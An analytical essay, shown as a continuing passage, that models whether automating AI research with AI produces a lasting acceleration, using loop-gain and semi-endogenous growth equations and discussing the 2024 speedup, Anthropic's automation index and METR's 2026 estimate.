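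The survey also measures engineers' productivity rather than research input. Quadrupling productivity does not quadruple research input, because experiments need compute too. The engineers rated a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap to Claude Opus 4.8.

The table shows how the loop gain changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Loop gain | Lasting gain from a surge, in log points, multiplied by |
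|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| Productivity rose 2-fold | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| Productivity rose 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| Fourfold rise applies only to staff, with a weight of one third | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| Scores rise by 4 ECI points per log point, not 6.5 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| r is 0.83, as in chess | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| r is 1.89, as in one estimate for language models | 1.06 | No limit |
| The whole fourfold rise came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 | No limit |

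The last row matters because 9 percent is an average over more than a year of model releases. If older models contributed little to research and recent ones contributed a lot, the current effect of each point is larger than the average.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how to use research spending to estimate the loop gain. An older study of the trade-off between training and running models implies that one more ECI point is equivalent to running 15 to 30 percent more copies of an AI researcher. The effect on total research is that percentage times the agents' share of research spending. If the share is 5 percent, the loop gain is 0.05 to 0.10. For the loop gain to reach 1, agents would have to account for at least half of all research spending.

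This method relies on an out-of-date study, and it underestimates the loop gain if agents are much more useful than their cost suggests. Even so, the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of at least five. A loop gain of 0.6 is best treated as an illustration of how the loop would change a surge. As an average since early 2025, it is more likely too high than too low.

### Crossing the threshold

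The loop gain has probably risen as models have improved. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for Claude models released in 2025.

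If the loop gain rises with capability, a surge can make the loop gain exceed 1 sooner. Suppose the loop gain stays at 0.6 until models score 20 ECI points more than today, then rises above 1. In the running example, where scores normally rise by 16.9 points a year, the laboratory reaches that level after about 14 months without the surge. With the surge, it takes about 11 months, so the laboratory gets there shortly before the surge ends. Growth then keeps rising even after staff and chips return to their old growth rate.

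Without the surge, the laboratory would have crossed the threshold three months later. With constant outside input, it would take longer, but its software level would still eventually reach any given threshold. A surge can determine whether a laboratory ever reaches a threshold only if its progress would otherwise stop short, for example because outside input is shrinking.

Several laboratories can also cross the threshold together. In Burtsev's model, improvements at one laboratory raise research productivity at others through publications, shared software or staff who change jobs. Suppose two laboratories each have a loop gain of 0.6 from their own improvements and 0.5 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined loop gain is 1.1, so a surge at one would make both accelerate, and they would keep accelerating after it ended.

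### Growth spurts

A loop gain above 1 may not last. Cunningham and colleagues use the term growth spurt for an acceleration that begins to sustain itself and then stalls. They expect AI to be better at improving some algorithms than others, and particularly good at improving those whose results are easy to check.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the training run becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process needed no compute, the run would be only twice as efficient, because the other process would still use as much compute as before. The loop gain therefore falls towards zero as the first process improves, unless AI also learns to improve the second.

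Some algorithms also have a natural limit on their efficiency. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50 percent of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double the code's efficiency.

A growth spurt can look much like a surge, even though outside input stays constant. If the loop gain is 1.2 until the software level has risen tenfold and 0.5 afterwards, with lambda and beta both 1, growth rises from 1.10 to 1.74 log points a year over the first tenfold improvement, which takes 1.7 years. It then falls to 0.55 over the next tenfold improvement, which takes 2.5 years. After a surge, growth instead returns to its old rate because staff and chips are still expanding.

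Burtsev also expects an acceleration to end once further progress becomes hard enough, unless a scientific advance opens new opportunities. Data, experimental compute and training compute could each become a bottleneck sooner. Cunningham and Whitfill do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Conditions under full automation

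In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) start by assuming that AI has fully automated AI research. Ord sets out the mathematics of this case. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Research input then rises in proportion to the software level, so f is 1 and the loop gain equals r. With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if r is above 1.

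This condition is easy to compare with historical data. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, in the conventional model, AI progress would accelerate if algorithms have improved faster than research input has grown. Eth and Davidson estimate that r is between 1 and 4. Most other central estimates are also above 1, but the one for chess is not.

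The condition is stricter if AI researchers need compute for experiments. If experimental compute has a constant weight of two thirds in research input and does not grow, f is one third, so r would have to exceed 3. Duplicated work slows an acceleration. For a given r, halving lambda doubles the time growth takes to double.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Full automation may be far off, and Tadepalli asks instead whether AI is improving fast enough while humans still do some of the research. He separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. For a lasting acceleration with a fixed number of researchers and chips, both have to improve fast enough:

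efficiency returns = lambda × eta / beta > 1

capability returns = lambda × mu / ((1 − sigma) × beta) > 1

When technology improves by 1 percent, efficiency rises by eta percent and the share of tasks that only humans can do falls by mu percent. Sigma, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is again 0.61. As technology advances, the loop gain approaches the smaller of the two returns.

Making AI more efficient can raise research only up to a limit, because humans must still do the remaining tasks. In Tadepalli's model, raising the share of tasks that AI can do from 50 to 90 percent raises this limit from 5.9 to about 370 times what the human staff could achieve alone. The amount of work the chips can do also limits research. If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and its chips can do the work of 500 more, its research cannot exceed that of 1,500 people, even if AI can do almost every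 task.

Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns is the r of 1.07 given earlier. To estimate capability returns, he combines METR's time horizon with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. Counting only horizon growth from better algorithms, he puts capability returns at 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

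He then drew 200,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs and checked both conditions for each.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49 percent |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37 percent |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7 percent |
| Neither holds | 7 percent |

The 49 percent is the share of combinations that meet both conditions when Tadepalli draws the inputs from ranges he chose to span the published estimates, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share, particularly because the central estimate of efficiency returns is so close to 1. The share is zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent among the fifth with the fastest.

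The result also doesn't show when growth would start to accelerate. The conditions describe what eventually happens as technology advances, and growth could slow before it accelerates.

Including experimental compute could change the result. If the calculation used the combined growth of staff and compute (1.15 log points a year) instead of staff growth alone, efficiency returns would be 0.80 and the central estimate would fail the condition. The model also leaves out research that AI fully automates, and it represents AI that outperforms the best human researchers only as an efficiency gain.

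A more robust finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck, since its returns are the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. Neither condition depends on the number of researchers or chips, so a temporary surge in either can change when the acceleration happens but not whether it does.

### When AI revenue pays for more research

Better AI brings in money that pays for more chips and staff, so these inputs are partly inside the feedback loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this economic feedback together with the technological feedback between fields of research in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simple simulation based on AI trends, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that this result holds even with bottlenecks if automation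 advances fast enough.

| Work | Research that AI does | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | All of it | r above 1 |
| Tadepalli | A growing share, never all | Efficiency returns and capability returns both above 1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, without revenue | Any amount | Loop gain above 1 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Different shares in different sectors | Technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns |

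With economic feedback, progress can accelerate even if the loop gain is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues give a version of this condition that also applies to a single company. If the company spends a constant share of its revenue on compute, and data is not a constraint, the condition is:

loop gain + 6.5 × v + 6.5 × v × r × w > 1

Here v is the rise in revenue, in log points, from one more ECI point, and w is the weight of compute in research input. The second term represents revenue spent on larger training runs, and the third represents revenue spent on research compute. With a loop gain of 0.56, an r of 1 and a w of two thirds, the company passes the threshold if each ECI point raises its revenue by more than about 4 percent.

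Actual revenue has grown faster than that. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about threefold a year at AI companies, and the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, so revenue has grown by 8 percent per point. But 8 percent overstates the effect of better models, because some of the growth comes from customers who are only now adopting AI. If better models caused half of the growth, AI companies would be almost exactly at the threshold. With a loop gain of 0.19 instead of 0.56, they would be below it.

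The economic loop is also slower than the software loop, because a company has to earn the money and then wait for data centres to be built. For now, investors fund most of the laboratories' spending, so budgets depend more on what investors expect AI to earn than on current revenue. A surge that raised those expectations could bring in money for expansion before the better models had earned anything, but investors could stop funding just as quickly if they were disappointed.

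## Telling a passing surge from a lasting acceleration in the data

While a laboratory's staff and chips are growing unusually fast, its rate of progress is not enough to tell whether the speedup will last. A passing surge, a permanent rise in input growth and a self-sustaining feedback loop all speed up progress at first. They can be clearly told apart only later, and the first two only after the growth of staff and chips has fallen back.

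The table compares growth, relative to normal, in three laboratories whose software normally triples every year, with lambda and beta both 1. The first goes through the one-year surge of the running example. The second expands just as fast but never stops, so its input keeps growing ninefold a year. The third keeps its staff and chips constant, but its AI systems contribute enough research to give it a loop gain of 1.4.

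| Years since the start | One-year surge | Permanently faster input growth | Loop gain of 1.4, constant staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.93 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.98 | 9.00 |

After one year, all three laboratories are improving their software 1.8 times as fast as normal, and their software is at 5, 5 and 4.3 times its starting level. A year later, software growth in the first laboratory is almost back to normal, while in the third it is nine times its normal rate.

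Data on inputs would identify the third laboratory much sooner, because it accelerates without hiring anyone or buying chips. The effects are harder to separate in real AI companies, which have been adding staff and chips while also handing more work to AI.

### A false rise in the returns to research

A surge also distorts the usual estimate of r, which divides the growth of the software level by the growth of research input. In the running example, r is 1 throughout, but the ratio is 0.73 in the surge year and 1.39 the year after. An analyst who assumed balanced growth would conclude that returns to research had nearly doubled and had passed 1, above which fully automated research could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

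The ratio is too low while the software level lags behind the added input, and too high while it catches up.

The correction follows from the equation for growth, d(ln g)/dt = lambda × n − beta × g. Adding it up over any period and solving for r gives:

r = (growth of A) / (growth of R − (change in ln g) / lambda)

Growth of A and R here means total growth over the period, in log points. The analyst subtracts the change in ln g from input growth. The result is smaller than input growth if progress has sped up, and larger if progress has slowed down, because the change in ln g is then negative.

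| Period | Growth of A | Growth of R | Uncorrected ratio | Change in ln g | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge year | 1.61 | 2.20 | 0.73 | +0.59 | 1.00 |
| First year after | 1.53 | 1.10 | 1.39 | −0.43 | 1.00 |
| Second year after | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.10 | −0.11 | 1.00 |

Cunningham and colleagues note that the uncorrected ratio is approximately right while algorithms improve at a steady pace. They don't expect this to hold if AI feedback pushes growth off the balanced path, and they leave measurement in that case to future work.

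The correction needs a value for lambda, which is hard to measure. If the analyst assumed 0.5 in this example instead of the true value of 1, the corrected r would be 1.58 in the surge year and 0.78 in the year after. Since r should be the same in both years, the right lambda is the one that makes the two estimates agree. An analyst can therefore use a surge followed by a slowdown to estimate both lambda and r.

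Errors in g limit this method because the formula uses growth rates at the first and last moments of the period, which are harder to measure than average rates. Overestimating the final growth rate by 20 percent would raise the surge-year estimate of r from 1 to 1.13.

An analyst can use the same formula to detect AI feedback. If the analyst counts only staff and chips as input, the formula gives r / (1 − loop gain) instead of r, so an r of 1 and a loop gain of 0.6 give 2.5. A negative result indicates a loop gain above 1. The result is negative for the third laboratory in the first table because its growth rises although its staff and chips do not. A passing surge without feedback gives the same r before, during and after the surge.

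### Four explanations for the speedup of 2024

The clearest speedup in public data came in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards, although it warns that ECI estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. It also reports that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

The faster pace has since stayed roughly steady. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, gives a best score of 122 in March 2023 and 174 in November 2026. Between those dates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The best score therefore rose by about 6 points a year in the first period, 18 in the second and 19 in the third. These rates compare single models whose scores are uncertain by several points, so the last two are practically equal.

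| Explanation | When progress should speed up | What should happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in research input after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | Gradually, from 2023 | Growth returns to normal once input growth does, and the lead remains |
| A one-off gain from reasoning models | In a jump, from September 2024 | The old slope returns, at a higher level |
| Faster growth in training compute | As soon as larger models are ready | The old slope returns as soon as compute growth does |
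| AI feedback | Once AI does useful research | The pace keeps rising if the loop gain does, even if staff and chips grow more slowly |

Faster input growth fits the timing of the change but cannot explain its size. In the running example, algorithms contribute 42 percent of normal growth in the ECI, and training compute contributes the rest. For total growth to rise by 90 percent without faster growth in training compute, algorithms would have to improve 3.1 times as fast as normal. In a semi-endogenous model with an r of 1, research input would have to grow at least 31-fold a year to sustain that pace. Staff at leading laboratories grew only two- to threefold a year, with no clear sign of a speedup.

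Training compute has a similar problem. With a slope of 6.5 ECI points per log point of compute, an extra 7 points a year would require training compute to grow 13-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. There is little data on training compute after 2024, but such a large change in the trend would be hard to miss.

AI feedback came too late to start the speedup. Even in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity.

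Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to data from 2023 onwards and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best description was one straight line for reasoning models and another for all other models. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. The line for these models starts with a jump and then rises two to three times as fast as the line for other models.

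Models without this training seem to have kept improving at close to the old pace. In Epoch AI's list of record scores, the top score for such models rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, or between 9 and 10 points a year. This evidence is only suggestive, because the scores are imprecise and laboratories were by then putting more of their effort into reasoning models.

The estimated break in April 2024 precedes the first reasoning models by several months, but the method may explain the gap. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines with a single breakpoint. If the lines have to meet there, they can match a later jump only by starting the steeper line before it. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up in October 2024, which fits the release of reasoning models better.

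The steeper slope for reasoning models is also evidence against a purely one-off gain, which would have raised the level of the ECI without changing its slope. If the growth equation applied to such a gain, progress would slow for a while afterward. For example, a gain that doubled the software level would at first halve its growth rate if beta is 1. A new method can avoid this slowdown by making easier improvements available, as reinforcement learning seems to have done.

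Reinforcement learning may have gone through a surge. Companies can expand it very quickly while it is a small part of training, but its share of training compute cannot keep rising. The essay *METR Time Horizons* works through a case in which the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months for two years and then every seven months again. The slowdown would begin in 2026 and be complete in 2027. The horizon would stay about ten times as long as on the old trend, or two years ahead of it.

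The ECI had not slowed by November 2026. Either gains from reinforcement learning have lasted longer than in this case, or something else has replaced them. The writer Ramez Naam argued that the level of AI capability had risen but that progress had not kept accelerating. The best public scores since 2024 support him, showing one increase in the rate and then a nearly straight line. This is evidence against a loop gain well above 1 during that time, but it does not rule out a weaker feedback loop that has offset a slowdown elsewhere.

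### The share of research that Claude leads

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI's role in research grew quickly in 2026. The company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each month how much of it Claude did. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request and a person approves the result. The share of the work that Claude led rose from 1 percent in March to 3, 12, 14, 22 and then 26 percent in August, according to Globaia. No part of the work was fully automated.

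Anthropic used Claude to produce the ratings and checked them against staff ratings. Claude's ratings matched the staff ratings exactly 59 percent of the time and were within one level, on a scale from 0 to 5, 97 percent of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task matched exactly 35 percent of the time, so the measure is at least as consistent as human judgement.

The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without speeding up research much if the remaining tasks, or a shortage of compute for experiments, limited the overall pace.

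A rising share is also compatible with a passing surge, because the share cannot exceed 100 percent. It rose by an average of 5 percentage points a month, and at that rate would reach 100 percent about 15 months after August. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which research is plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027. Once the share reaches 100 percent, AI could raise research input only by doing the same tasks better or faster.

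### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the first detailed outside study of whether progress at an AI company had sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and analysing internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

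The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores for the company's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Part of this speedup doesn't show up in public scores because the newest models in METR's data are unreleased. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models. The public models alone could still fit a one-time jump with the Mythos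 models and no lasting change in the rate of progress, as thezvi points out.

When METR included other developers' models, the speedup shrank to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's models trailed the best ones in 2025 and have since caught up. In that case part of its speedup is temporary, because a company that catches up by adopting methods others already know will run out of them. The other possible reason is that competitors had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low.

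METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup today, but believes other causes played a large role in late 2025. The automation index supports this timing. Claude led only 1 percent of the work in March 2026, five months after scores began to rise faster, although it was already assisting with much more.

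Anthropic's staff report far larger effects. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

We can use the growth equation to check whether feedback could be this strong. If Anthropic's index responds to compute in the same way as the ECI, the 14 extra points in a year mean that software ended the year 8.6 times as advanced as it would have been on its old path. The table shows how much research input would have had to jump in October 2025 to produce this gain, and how much for the smaller speedup of 1.4.

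| Speedup in scores | lambda | r | Required immediate rise in research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1 | 1 | 12-fold |
| 1.9 | 1 | 1.89 | 4-fold |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 3-fold |

Even the 12-fold rise in productivity reported by staff would not be enough for the first row, because it applies to labour and not to experiments. If labour has a weight of one third and compute for experiments does not change, research input rises by only a factor of 2.3. That nearly explains a speedup of 1.4, but not one of 1.9 unless r is much higher than 1.

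The rest of the measured speedup could have several explanations. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. New training methods could also have brought one-off gains, as reasoning models did.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of its reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of the conclusions but finds it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details could help competitors go faster, and promised a report with the company's own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid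 Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### One jump or a continuing loop

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the speedup was a single jump or part of a continuing feedback loop. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, put METR's estimates into its own model. According to Globaia's summary of the results, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate if today's pace holds, and four to five if each improvement speeds up the next. The publication Scheme points out that both readings fit METR's data equally well. It also considers whether one larger training run produced most of the jump and the real speedup is only a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

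Semi-endogenous theory adds a third possibility, that today's pace will not last. If AI raised research input once and then stopped improving as a researcher, growth would fall back towards normal, just as it does after laboratories stop expanding. A year after a 12-fold jump, with lambda and beta both 1, software would be improving only 1.4 times as fast as normal. For the pace to stay doubled for years, AI would have to keep increasing research input at a high rate.

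The newest models are slight evidence against such a fading jump. Adding them raised the estimated speedup from 1.7 to 1.9, whereas a slowdown would have lowered it. But the increase is small compared with the uncertainty of either estimate.

### How long a record is needed

Noticing an acceleration takes much less time than finding out whether it will last. Ho and colleagues tested detection on simulated benchmark results in which capability suddenly began to rise two, four or eight times as fast. They fitted a line with one bend and counted it as an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor. With moderate noise, and if progress sped up across all models, this method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months.

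Noise affects detection time much more than the size of the acceleration does. Raising noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 percent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

The method also often detects accelerations that did not happen. In simulations without any acceleration, it detected one 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to decide when to investigate further. On real data, it estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just below the threshold of 2. In a later summary, they add that real accelerations may be gradual, which a method that fits a single bend does not handle well.

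An analyst can tell whether an acceleration lasts only after input growth has slowed and the slowdown has had time to affect test scores. The next table gives the ECI's yearly rise in the running example, where training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the normal rise is 16.9 points.

| Year | One-year surge | Permanently faster input growth | Cumulative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 0 |
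| 2 | 19.7 | 23.5 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 24.0 | 10.1 |

In the year after the surge, scores still rise almost as fast as during it. An analyst who expected an immediate slowdown could mistake this for proof that the acceleration is permanent. The difference of 3.8 points at the end of the second year is about half the width of the uncertainty range for a single leading model. By the end of the third year it is 10.1 points, which should be clear even in noisy data. The difference would take longer to become clear with a lambda of 0.5 or a long delay between discovery and release.

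For AI companies, this wait has probably not begun. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. Revenue is not research input, but it pays for staff and chips, and its growth shows no sign of slowing. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next twelve months, but is not confident in that assessment.

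If compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI's projections suggest, it would begin to be clear from test scores around 2030 whether the acceleration is lasting. A strong feedback loop would be detectable sooner, because scores would keep accelerating even if staff and chips grew no faster than before. Monthly figures for staff, experimental compute and agent compute, published alongside the scores of unreleased models, would make it possible to tell earlier still.
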